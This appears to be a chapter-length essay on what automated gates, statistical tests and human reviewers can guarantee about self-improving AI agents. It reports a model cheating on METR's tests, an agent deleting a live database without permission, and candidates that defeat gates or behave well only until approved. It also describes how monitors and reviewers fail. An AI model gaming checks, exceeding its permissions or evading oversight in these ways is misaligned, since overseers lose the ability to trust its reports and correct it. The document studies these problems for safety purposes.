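In the SWE-bench audits, engineers could usually say what a good test should have accepted. Evaluators of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, faced a harder problem in June 2026, because the result depended on what they counted as success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the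 same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the estimates under three scoring rules:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
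| As success | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same model and the same recorded attempts. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, and four succeed honestly, three cheat and three fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluators leave out the attempts that cheat, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rule puts tasks of this length beyond the model's time horizon.

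When there are few long tasks, small changes in the success rate can change the estimate a lot. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts made the problem worse because it removed data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains.

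More long tasks would narrow the interval but would not show which rule is right. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model will do a job as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can satisfy the scorer, which is weak evidence of how it would do on work without such loopholes. Evaluators have to choose what counts as completing a task, and here that choice changed the result far more than most improvements in a model would.

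METR said that none of the three numbers robustly measured the model's capabilities. Even without a reliable score, it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems in software and research work. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

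### What a passed check establishes

External checks are most conclusive when they cover everything people want from a solution. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size, a problem of the kind given to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and tests them. If all 11 fit inside a smaller hexagon than anyone has found before, the solution is an improvement, however the system found it. The solution does not have to work on any other problem, so there are no untested cases. A checked proof is almost as conclusive once mathematicians agree that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about.

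In such fields, a verifier can also correct a model that scores itself. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a majority answer also had to pass a Lean proof check. Averaged over nine benchmarks, one model scored 35.40 when trained this way and 35.56 when trained on true answers.

Tests of ordinary software establish less, because passing them shows only that the code works in the cases they include. Adding tests helps, particularly tests based on problems that customers have reported, but the model may still write code with a mistake that every test misses. A company that trains on test results therefore also needs to check a sample of the accepted functions by some other method.

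The outcome that matters for a diet may take years to measure. The company can quickly count how many customers stay after an apology letter, but that doesn't show whether the letter was adequate. Even the database checks, which take a fraction of a second, depend on people's judgment. A test with two customers called David Jones will catch the faulty function only after someone has realised that customers can share a name and has decided to keep both records.

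## What an automated acceptance test can guarantee

Adding a test for customers called David Jones repairs the standard for one function. More is at stake when the system proposes changes to itself, because each accepted change also shapes later proposals. Suppose the company's database agent keeps suggesting new versions of its own instructions and code. An automatic gate compares each version with the current one and accepts or rejects it, and nobody at the company reads the changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask what such a gate can guarantee.

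They write J(p) for the true score of a program p, meaning how well it really does what people want. Nobody may be able to calculate this score. The gate V(p, q) compares the current program p with a candidate q, and it always finishes with a 1 (accept) or a 0 (reject). A gate is sound if it never accepts a non-improvement:

if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p)

It is complete if it never rejects an improvement:

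if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1

It is hard to make a gate both sound and complete. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate can be sound by rejecting every change or complete by accepting every change.

### A candidate that reverses the verdict

Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for all programs. In their proof, a program's true score is 1 if it finishes and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0, so only a program that outputs 1 would be an improvement.

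The candidate contains a copy of the gate. When the candidate runs, it uses this copy to compute the gate's verdict on itself, then performs badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it.

| Gate's verdict | Candidate's output | Candidate's true score | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0, the same as the current program | The gate accepts a non-improvement, so it is not sound |
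| Reject | 1 | 1, better than the current program | The gate rejects an improvement, so it is not complete |

The candidate always finishes because the gate inside it always finishes. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can use its own full code without needing an endless series of descriptions nested inside one another. The simplest example is a program that prints its own text.

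For the database, the candidate would be a version of the agent that removes duplicates properly only if the gate would reject it. No honest developer would write that, and the company could add a rule to the gate that bans it. But adding the rule creates a new gate, and the same proof can be used to construct a new candidate based on that gate.

### How close this is to Rice's theorem

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates comes close to restating Rice's theorem, which logicians have known since 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, not how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure that always finishes can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. For any given current program, "scores higher than the current program" is a property of this kind.

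Their proof also gives a specific program that defeats the gate. They show that even an easier job is impossible, in which the gate doesn't have to judge every candidate but only has to pick one improvement from a list if the list contains any. This holds even if the gate can read the code of the program that writes the list. That program can start the list with a candidate that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, and fill the rest with copies of the current program. The gate fails if it picks the first candidate or a copy, because neither choice is an improvement, and it fails if it picks nothing, because the first candidate is then an improvement it missed.

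### Random and hidden gates

Moser and colleagues show that letting a gate toss coins does not help, even if the gate may be wrong up to a third of the time on each pair of programs. A candidate cannot predict which verdict to reverse when the gate is random, but an ordinary program can compute which verdict is more likely. Suppose the gate tosses three coins before each verdict. The program can run the gate on all eight possible sequences of heads and tails and give the majority verdict, so it accepts if six sequences lead to acceptance. Since the random gate is right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair, the majority verdict is always right. The program would then be a sound and complete gate that uses no coins, which the earlier proof rules out.

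This argument applies to gates that meet the one-third limit on every pair of programs. A gate may still be right 99% of the time on a particular agent's proposals.

Hiding the gate's code doesn't restore the guarantee either, because a candidate that defeats the gate exists whether or not anyone can find it. Secrecy makes that candidate harder to build, so it is a defence against a particular attacker, but it weakens as the agent observes which of its proposals the gate accepts. A gate that changes with experience has the same problem, since some candidate defeats it in each state it can reach.

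A developer could block the self-referring candidate by generating proposals without access to the gate or feedback from it. The agent could not then learn from its rejected proposals, a severe restriction on a system that is supposed to improve itself.

### What limits on time and proposals restore

Engineers already use a more practical restriction: they limit how long each test may run and how many candidates the gate considers. Moser and colleagues describe a gate that runs the current program for at most T steps, then tries at most B candidates in turn. Each candidate must be generated within a fixed time and can then run for at most T steps. A program that does not produce the right output within T steps scores 0. The gate picks the first candidate that scores higher than the current program.

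This gate always finishes because every step has a limit. It picks a candidate only if that candidate improves the score measured within the time limit, and it always finds such a candidate if there is one among the B candidates and the generator produces them all in time.

The time limit also stops the candidate that reverses verdicts. Suppose T is 1,000 steps and there are 20 candidates, so the gate may need more than 20,000 steps to test them all. A candidate that ran the whole gate inside itself would reach its 1,000-step limit before it computed the verdict, and would score 0. The limits can change between rounds, provided the gate can calculate them before it starts.

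However, the restored guarantee covers only the measured score, no longer the true one. If the company allows one minute for each of ten test lists, the gate can guarantee that an accepted version passes more of those tests within the time limit. It guarantees nothing about a two-hour job cleaning the whole database.

### Five improvements that make things worse

Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which each update raises the measured score and lowers the true one. In an example with ten tasks, the original program solves all ten but takes slightly longer than the time limit on each. Each update then makes the program fast enough on one task but wrong on another.

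| Version | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After update 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After update 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate's verdict on the measured score is correct every time, but it doesn't detect the loss because a slow correct answer and a wrong answer both score 0. None of these programs contains a copy of the gate or is designed to deceive it, so the limits that stop the self-referring candidate don't prevent this failure.

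Occasional tests with a longer time limit expose the problem. If the longer test allows enough time for the slow answers, the original program scores 10 and the version after update 3 scores 7. The company must run this test on an earlier version as well as the latest one. After update 5 the program scores 5 under either limit, so a long test of that version alone would suggest that the short tests had been accurate all along. The company also needs to keep the old versions so that it can go back to one.

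Long tests take a lot of time, so Moser and colleagues suggest using the short limit in each round and the longer one from time to time. In their example, a long test after every second update would reveal the problem when the program had lost two tasks. An agent that learned the testing schedule might do more damage between long tests, but how quickly is an open question.

The example is deliberately extreme, since most developers would investigate if a working program scored 0 out of 10. It also involves only losses that a longer test can reveal. If none of the ten tasks includes a couple who share an email address, a longer test won't show that an update has started merging such couples' records.

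### The Gödel machine

A gate could instead demand proof. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the computer, the program's initial code, the designer's assumptions about the environment, and a utility function u that defines what the machine should maximise, such as its expected future reward. The searcher works through possible rewrites and proofs until it proves a statement of the form

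u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

and the machine then switches to the new code.

For a Gödel machine, the value of continuing to search includes the value of every better rewrite it might find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the machine's expected reward from 100 to 110 but end the search, while further searching would bring an expected reward of 113. If its axioms are true, the machine cannot prove that switching now is better, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine does make is the best choice open to it, given its axioms and utility function.

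The machine can replace even its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. The designer's standard, including any mistakes in it, therefore governs every later change. Schmidhuber notes that if the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

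If its axioms are true, the Gödel machine accepts only real improvements, but it has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Moser and colleagues show that with their simple score, any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. Suppose the current program runs forever without producing an output. Any program that outputs 1 would be better, but to prove this the machine must prove that the current program will never finish. A computer can list everything provable from the machine's axioms by working through all possible proofs in order, but no computer can list all the programs that never finish without including some that do. Some improvements therefore cannot be proved.

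Schmidhuber thinks these limits matter little in practice. Rice's theorem covers infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Some improvements are also easy to prove, such as doubling the speed of a frequently used subroutine. He adds that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either".

That last claim is doubtful, because developers regularly adopt changes that do well in tests without proving that they help, and many of those changes are improvements. The Gödel machine could use test results too, since its proofs can be about expected reward. But it would need axioms that give the probabilities of events in its environment, and nobody has such axioms for a large language model and its users.

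### Accepting changes on statistical evidence

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test. The gate compares the candidate with the current system on newly sampled examples and accepts only if the evidence is strong enough. The designer chooses a limit δ on the chance that the gate will ever accept a non-improvement, and the gate divides δ among its attempts. One way is to give attempt k the share

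α = δ / (k(k + 1))

If δ is 5%, the chance of a wrong acceptance is at most 2.5% on the first attempt, 0.83% on the second and 0.42% on the third. These limits never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are.

Smaller shares require more examples. Wu and colleagues give a number that is enough for one simple test to accept a real improvement with a chosen probability. At 90%, an improvement of five percentage points needs about 9,500 examples on the first attempt and 14,700 on the tenth. A one-point improvement needs 25 times as many. Other tests may need fewer.

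Without such a test, mistakes are common. In one experiment, a gate adopted any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks. Over 40 rounds, it adopted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The statistical guarantee covers only one declared score, and it holds only if the system cannot rewrite the gate, choose the gate's test data or alter the record of how much of δ the gate has used. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the gate will accept any changes.

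Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared five acceptance tests, or gates, on agents that changed their own instructions, memory and ways of working. They ran 30 rounds of proposed changes with two language models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. The gates used 200 examples to accept or reject changes, and the researchers used 300 others to measure each change's actual effect. Their own gate, TRUST, limits the share of accepted changes that cause a serious loss, which is less strict than limiting the chance of any mistake. The figures below are averages over the six combinations of model and benchmark.

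| Gate | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Improvements that the gate accepted | Final gain in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any higher score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| Limits the chance of error in each round separately | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |
| Wu and colleagues' method, looser version | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| Wu and colleagues' method, stricter version | 0% | 0% | 0 |

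The strictest gate accepted nothing in any run. This is unsurprising because, by the calculation above, 200 examples would be enough only for an improvement of about 34 points on the first attempt. The gate that accepted any higher score was wrong almost half the time, yet its final gain was close to TRUST's and was larger in two of the six combinations. Its mistakes mainly made its results less stable. Its largest fall from an earlier score averaged 5 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

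TRUST's measured results are much better than its formal guarantee. With the settings in this experiment, it guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates will lose ten points or more. Even this guarantee depends on an assumption about how much reusing the same examples biases the results, and Gao, Qi and Cui do not know how to find the exact correction from data.

These experiments are compatible with the impossibility proofs, which rule out a gate that is right about every possible program. TRUST had to handle only the changes that two models proposed in 30 rounds. A gate that is wrong about some programs can still be useful.

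Statistical gates may become more restrictive over very long periods. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers a gate that uses a measurement to separate safe changes from unsafe ones, although the two groups overlap on that measurement. Suppose the measurements form two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the gate may accept an average of one in a million unsafe changes. Its threshold must then be so high that it would accept only about 87 in a million safe changes. A gate that could prove half of the safe changes safe would accept 500,000 in a million.

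The figure of 87 depends heavily on how good the measurement is. If better tests moved the curves three standard deviations apart, the same formula would give about 40,000. Scrivens also tried a gate based on proof, which accepts a change only if it is small enough to stay within a region known to be safe. The gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes and no unsafe ones on GPT-2, an old and small language model, but the guarantee relied on estimates of how strongly the changes affect the model's behaviour.

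### When two runs leave the same record

All these gates assume that the evidence can distinguish success from failure, but sometimes it cannot. In their paper on anchors, Li and colleagues consider a monitor that reads a system's complete internal record, meaning every input, state, output and log entry available to the system. If two possible runs leave the same record but only one keeps to the goal, the monitor must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

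One of their examples is a coding agent that must update a particular service through an alias, a name that stands for the service's real address. If the alias points to a different service that gives identical responses, the agent's log will look exactly as it would after a successful update. Similarly, the company's agent might clean an old copy of the customer database and record that it had removed 412 duplicates, and even a careful reading of the log wouldn't reveal the mistake.

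The proof is almost immediate once such a pair of runs exists, but Li and colleagues say that developers must establish for each system whether one does. If the database sends a verified identity with every response, the two logs differ and the problem does not arise.

The result also concerns certainty, which a monitor may not need to do well on average. If the alias points to the wrong database once in a thousand runs, a monitor that always reports success is right 99.9% of the time. That may be good enough for removing duplicates but not for deleting medical records.

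### Gates that consult a person

Moser and colleagues point out that their theorems cover only fully automatic procedures, which excludes a gate that consults a person. They take this as a reason to base some decisions on information from outside the loop. But this exclusion is not evidence that people would succeed. To be sound and complete, a person would have to be right about every possible program, including whether a program that has already run for a year will ever finish.

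Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a related theorem. They prove that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether it will keep its goal forever. Anything that could do so would need abilities that no computer has. They say that the claim that people have such abilities "requires a separate argument", which they do not supply.

A candidate can also mislead a reviewer without containing a copy of the reviewer's mind. If the new version of the database agent can detect whether it is running on test data or live records, it can behave well until an engineer approves it and badly afterwards. The engineer would then be as mistaken as the automatic gate. Reviewers are also likely to make more ordinary mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, programming students accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs, even though they could run the code.

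The result about identical records applies to people too, because its proof does not assume that the monitor is a computer. An engineer who reads only the agent's log has no advantage over a program that reads it. The engineer can do better by opening the live database, or by phoning the clerk to ask whether Maria and Marco Rossi still have separate records. A program could make the same check if someone had thought to write it, but the engineer can also ask a question that nobody anticipated when building the gate.

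## What a human in the loop can and cannot guarantee

What a human in the loop can guarantee depends on her job. The term can mean an engineer who works through each change with the system, or one who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day. An engineer who can open the live database or phone the clerk can find mistakes that an automatic gate would miss, but only if her job gives her the time, information and power to do so.

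### What the system may ask

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human involvement by the questions a machine may ask a person. It uses the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person, and a question counts only if different answers can lead to different results.

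| Kind of involvement | What the system may ask | Example from the database |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Nothing that can change the result, so the person can only let the process continue or stop it | The agent shows the engineer one new function to accept or reject |
| Endpoint action | One real question, and the answer is the result | The agent shows three functions and the engineer picks one |
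| Involved interaction | More than one real question, possibly without limit | The agent asks whether a shared email address is enough for a merge, works on the answer, then asks about couples |

A monitor has little to do, so she may get tired or stop paying attention. She may also lack the courage to halt a system that is usually right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, is a particular danger for her. An endpoint action depends on a single judgement with no later check. The engineer may choose badly because the agent describes the three functions poorly or gives her too little time.

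Involved interaction gives people the most influence and shows them some of the steps behind the result. But long exchanges are tiring, the system may adapt to its user in unintended ways, and many small answers may hardly change the outcome. Chiodo and colleagues also point out that arrangements equivalent in theory can be very different for a person. For example, a person can pick one option from 1,048,576 (2²⁰) by answering twenty yes-or-no questions, but couldn't read the whole list if a computer presented it at the end.

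### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles for a person by what happens if she does nothing. Her role is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and corrective if the process produces decisions by default and she can only prevent or change them. The paper compares a person in the first role to a gate and a person in the second to a switch.

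The two classifications treat an "approve" button differently. If every new version of the agent needs the engineer's signature, Baum and Laux count her as part of the decision, however carelessly she signs. Chiodo and colleagues would call the same job trivial monitoring, because she cannot change what the new version contains. Both descriptions are useful, because updates stop when she is away even though her judgement can add little to them.

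Suppose the agent proposes a change every ten minutes, and the engineer is away from 5 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday. If each change needs her approval, 384 proposals will be waiting when she returns. If changes take effect unless she vetoes them, all 384 may already be in place.

One person can have both roles. An engineer who signs each release but only watches the training updates in between is in the loop for releases and on the loop for updates. Baum and Laux warn that someone who helps to run a process may lack the distance needed to oversee it. They suggest adding a second overseer who looks for patterns across the daily decisions but does not make them.

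Timing also limits what a corrective role can achieve. An engineer who reads the logs every Friday can improve next week's merges, but she is too late to prevent this week's. Watching each action as it happens may be impractical. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of items an hour in a research leader's email. The leader would lose the benefit of delegating if she approved each one, but she could miss a breach of confidence if she looked only at monthly patterns.

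They propose that before the agent starts, the engineer write down rules, values and conditions for when it should hand a decision back to her, then revise them after inspecting what it did. The company could likewise require its database agent to stop whenever a proposed change would alter the tests. This takes little of the engineer's time, but it protects the company only if someone has thought of the right conditions and the agent follows them.

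### Someone can stop the process

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, the first recorded death of this kind. An operator sat at the wheel and could brake or steer at any time. Citing the accident investigators' report, Chiodo and colleagues write that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its developers had not programmed it to recognise someone crossing away from a crosswalk. The software spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react.

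The operator had gone 19 minutes without a task and was looking down, allegedly at a phone. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The brake worked, but stopping the car in time also required an alert operator and an earlier warning.

A system that scores itself makes the warning harder to get. If the engineer plans to intervene when the agent's score falls, she may never do so, because a system that exploits its own scoring rule reports a rising score. The models that trained on their own majority votes reported rising scores while their accuracy fell. The alarm therefore has to use evidence that the agent does not produce, such as customer complaints, a fixed set of tests that it cannot edit, or merges that the clerk has checked. The switch must also be outside the code that the agent may rewrite. In the off-switch game, a system that is certain of its goal has little reason to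 leave the switch working.

Stopping a process does not undo its effects. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that a developer can restore a robot's earlier software, but this will not repair an object the robot has broken. Similarly, the company can restore last month's agent but cannot recall a medical bill that has reached the wrong spouse. Li and colleagues, in their paper on anchors, describe a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database without permission during a freeze on code changes. They recommend a check before any serious irreversible action.

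People can most reliably stop the system when nothing takes effect without a person's signature and the system cannot bypass that requirement. This causes delay, which the company could limit by requiring signatures only for deletions and changes to the scoring rule, and keeping copies of everything else so that it can reverse mistakes.

### Someone answers for the result

An organisation can most easily guarantee that someone is responsible, because it can name that person before the system runs. But naming someone does not give that person control. After the Uber crash, criminal and civil liability fell on the operator, despite allegations that the company's technology was flawed and its safety culture poor. Chiodo and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term for someone in this position, a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame and protects the faulty system, much as a car's crumple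 zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

They also argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explanation. If the engineer makes one choice at the end, the company knows exactly what she decided but may know little about how the agent reached its proposals. If she answers thirty questions along the way, the company can learn more about this from the record, but it is harder to tell which answer led to the harm.

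British courts faced a similar problem when workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure at several employers. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. The courts made employers liable in proportion to the exposure, so an employer responsible for 60% of it would pay 60% of the damages. Chiodo and colleagues suggest courts could draw on this approach when nobody can separate the effects of a person's answers from those of the machine.

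Baum and colleagues take a broader view of responsibility, arguing that whoever sets an agent's rules in advance must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. This view is especially useful when a system scores itself. Even if nobody at the company approved any of the agent's thousand scores, someone decided to let it do the scoring, and the company can hold that person accountable for the decision.

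Accountability may also make people check more carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions made more effort to verify information and showed less automation bias. This is a good reason to name a responsible person, provided that person has something to check and enough time to check it.

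### Someone notices the errors

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 updates in a month, and 1% of them are harmful. The engineer picks 20 at random and reviews them perfectly. The chance that she sees at least one harmful update is about

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. In more than four months out of five, a perfect review will find nothing wrong. To have a 90% chance of seeing one of the ten harmful updates, she would have to review about 205. If she recognises only half of the harmful updates she reads, her chance of finding one among 20 falls to just under 10%. Even when she finds one, the other nine may remain.

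Small samples are much better at detecting widespread failures than rare ones. Bodkin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a different kind of audit, in which the people responsible for a piece of work must explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If they would fail to explain 25% of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. A failure rate of 5% requires 90 audits for the same chance, and by the same formula a rate of 1% requires 459. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend using signs of risk to choose some of the work to audit when failures are rare.

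The agent's own scores would be a poor guide to risk. If it gives high scores to functions that merge couples, an engineer who reviews only its low-scoring work will miss those functions. She could instead review updates that change the tests or that raise the score while complaints rise. She would still need to review some updates at random, because her list of warning signs may be incomplete.

Long tasks cause another problem, because one mistake can affect every later step. Li and colleagues model a task as a series of steps with a checkpoint after every L steps. Each step is right with probability at least p, provided that the earlier ones were right. A stretch of L steps is therefore entirely right with probability at least s = pᴸ. If the reviewer corrects an error with probability at least q and never spoils correct work, the chance that any of k checkpoints leaves an error in place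 is at most

1 − [s + (1 − s)q]ᵏ

With p at 0.95 and 13 steps between checkpoints, s is about 0.513, so almost half the stretches may contain an error. A 100-step task needs eight checkpoints. If the reviewer corrects 99% of errors, each checkpoint succeeds with probability at least 0.513 + 0.487 × 0.99, or about 0.995. The probability that all eight succeed is then at least 96.2%.

| Errors the reviewer corrects | Upper limit on the chance that any checkpoint fails |
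|---|---|
| 99% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 33% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 50% | 89% |

These are limits rather than forecasts, since the system may recover from an error by itself. Even so, regular checks guarantee little without a very good reviewer. A more reliable system also helps. With p at 0.99, the same spacing rule allows 68 steps between checkpoints, so the task needs only two. The limit for a reviewer who corrects 70% of errors then falls from 72% to 27.5%.

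The company has to measure p and q against answers it trusts, because it cannot get these probabilities from the success rate that a self-scoring system reports. Li and colleagues add that both apply only to the setting where they were measured.

### How well reviewers do in practice

A reviewer who corrects 99% of errors would be exceptional, and the programming students in Wen and colleagues' experiment fell far short of that. Reviewers can also make good work worse, which the checkpoint calculation leaves out.

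The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. As Li and colleagues report, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working separately. For example, if a clerk classifies 80% of records correctly and an agent classifies 90% correctly, together they might reach 86%, so the company would have had fewer mistakes using the agent alone. This is an average, and some combinations may do better than either alone, so a company needs to test its own arrangement before assuming that a reviewer will reduce errors.

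Ben Green's 2022 article on government algorithms, which Li and colleagues cite, criticises laws and policies that require human oversight when nobody has validated how people and the algorithm will work together. Baum and Laux also cite experiments by Green and Chen in which people formally made the decisions, but an algorithm's risk assessments still changed those decisions and sometimes made them less accurate or less fair.

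A reviewer may lose an independent view without noticing. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care doctor who has used an early-warning system for so long that its predictions shape her sense of which patients are in danger. She can still override an alert, but she judges it with ideas she learned from the system. The engineer could have the same problem if she learned what a good merge looks like from examples the agent had scored.

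### When there is too much to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a software company that tried to double its output. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main code. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

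The company approached its target after ten months. By then, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | 19% | 84% |

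People commented on more pull requests than before but could not keep up with the growth. For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, there were about 3,100 at the end. The number that received a human comment rose from 390 to about 650, and the number without one from 610 to about 2,450. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved twice as many without comment.

Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging one of their pull requests that the company had labelled as written by AI. These results are evidence against a sudden fall in quality, and many of the missing reviews might have found little. But the measures are rough and miss undetected faults, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues also studied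 only one company, which had unusually favourable conditions and did not assign AI tools at random. Their evidence that human review declined is strong, but it does not establish how much harm followed.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, also links the growing volume of AI-assisted code to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. As an example of the opposite policy, it cites StrongDM, a company that forbids human review in its instructions to its coding agents. Developers in the study reported benefits from AI review, including help in deciding which changes needed their attention. This saves time, but if the same model writes the code and selects what people inspect, it may leave out its own mistakes.

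### Does oversight wear people out?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Repeated requests for approval cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They are also more likely to agree with the agent's recommendation if they see it before forming their own view, and over time they get less practice at the task itself.

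Bodkin and colleagues review earlier research and report no new experiment. Some of the best evidence for the last point comes from randomised experiments they cite, in which Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. Because the library was new to them, the results may not apply to an engineer who already knows her database well.

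Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a person can evaluate a search result when she likes, but has to authorise an agent's actions while its plan is already under way. The difference is real, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. The evidence for long-term decline among experienced overseers of agents is still early.

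Their remedies are more practical than a general instruction to stay alert:

- The reviewer records her own decision before she sees the agent's.
- She reviews a complete unit of work at once, which makes related actions easier to judge together.
- She takes breaks, changes tasks, and regularly does the work without AI.
- Someone without a stake in approval does the review, and the organisation rewards careful checking.
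- The organisation plants known errors to test whether she finds them.

The company can estimate q for the checkpoint calculation by planting errors. If the engineer catches 35 out of 50, her catch rate is about 70%. To be reasonably confident that her rate is above 99%, the company would need about 300 catches without a miss, because someone whose true rate was exactly 99% would still have about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, since an engineer may catch every missing semicolon and still approve a function that merges couples.

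### Oversight that works

Reviewers do better when they have reliable evidence and spend their time where it matters. Greenblatt and colleagues tested AI control, a method in which developers assume that a powerful model may try to subvert their safeguards. According to Li and colleagues, the experiments used a weaker but trusted model and a limited number of human audits to oversee a stronger untrusted model. This improved safety without requiring people to read everything.

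Auditing a sample of the accepted answers also kept training from going wrong in Moya and colleagues' experiment, although those audits were always right. Li and colleagues cite another set of constructed tests in which monitoring improved when the monitor could replay the evidence and had an explicit rule for comparing it with what should have happened.

The database engineer could use the same approach. The company could give her the original records, the merged ones and a written rule about couples, instead of asking her whether a new function looks good. An automatic check could flag every merge that involves two first names, and the clerk could phone some of those customers. A person would then review less code but be more likely to discover that Maria and Marco Rossi had lost a record.

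### The system learns the intended goal

Even a reviewer who catches every visible mistake may not know which goal the system has learned. Suppose every couple in the records she checks has first names that begin differently, such as Anna and Peter. An agent that has learned to keep couples' records separate will make the same decisions here as one that has learned to keep records separate when the first three letters of the first names differ. She can correctly approve every decision and still have no reason to think the agent will keep the records of a couple named Maria and Marco separate.

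Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Langosco and colleagues in which trained agents could still navigate after their surroundings changed, but pursued something that had accompanied the reward during training instead of the goal their designers intended. More approvals in the original surroundings would not have revealed the difference between the two goals.

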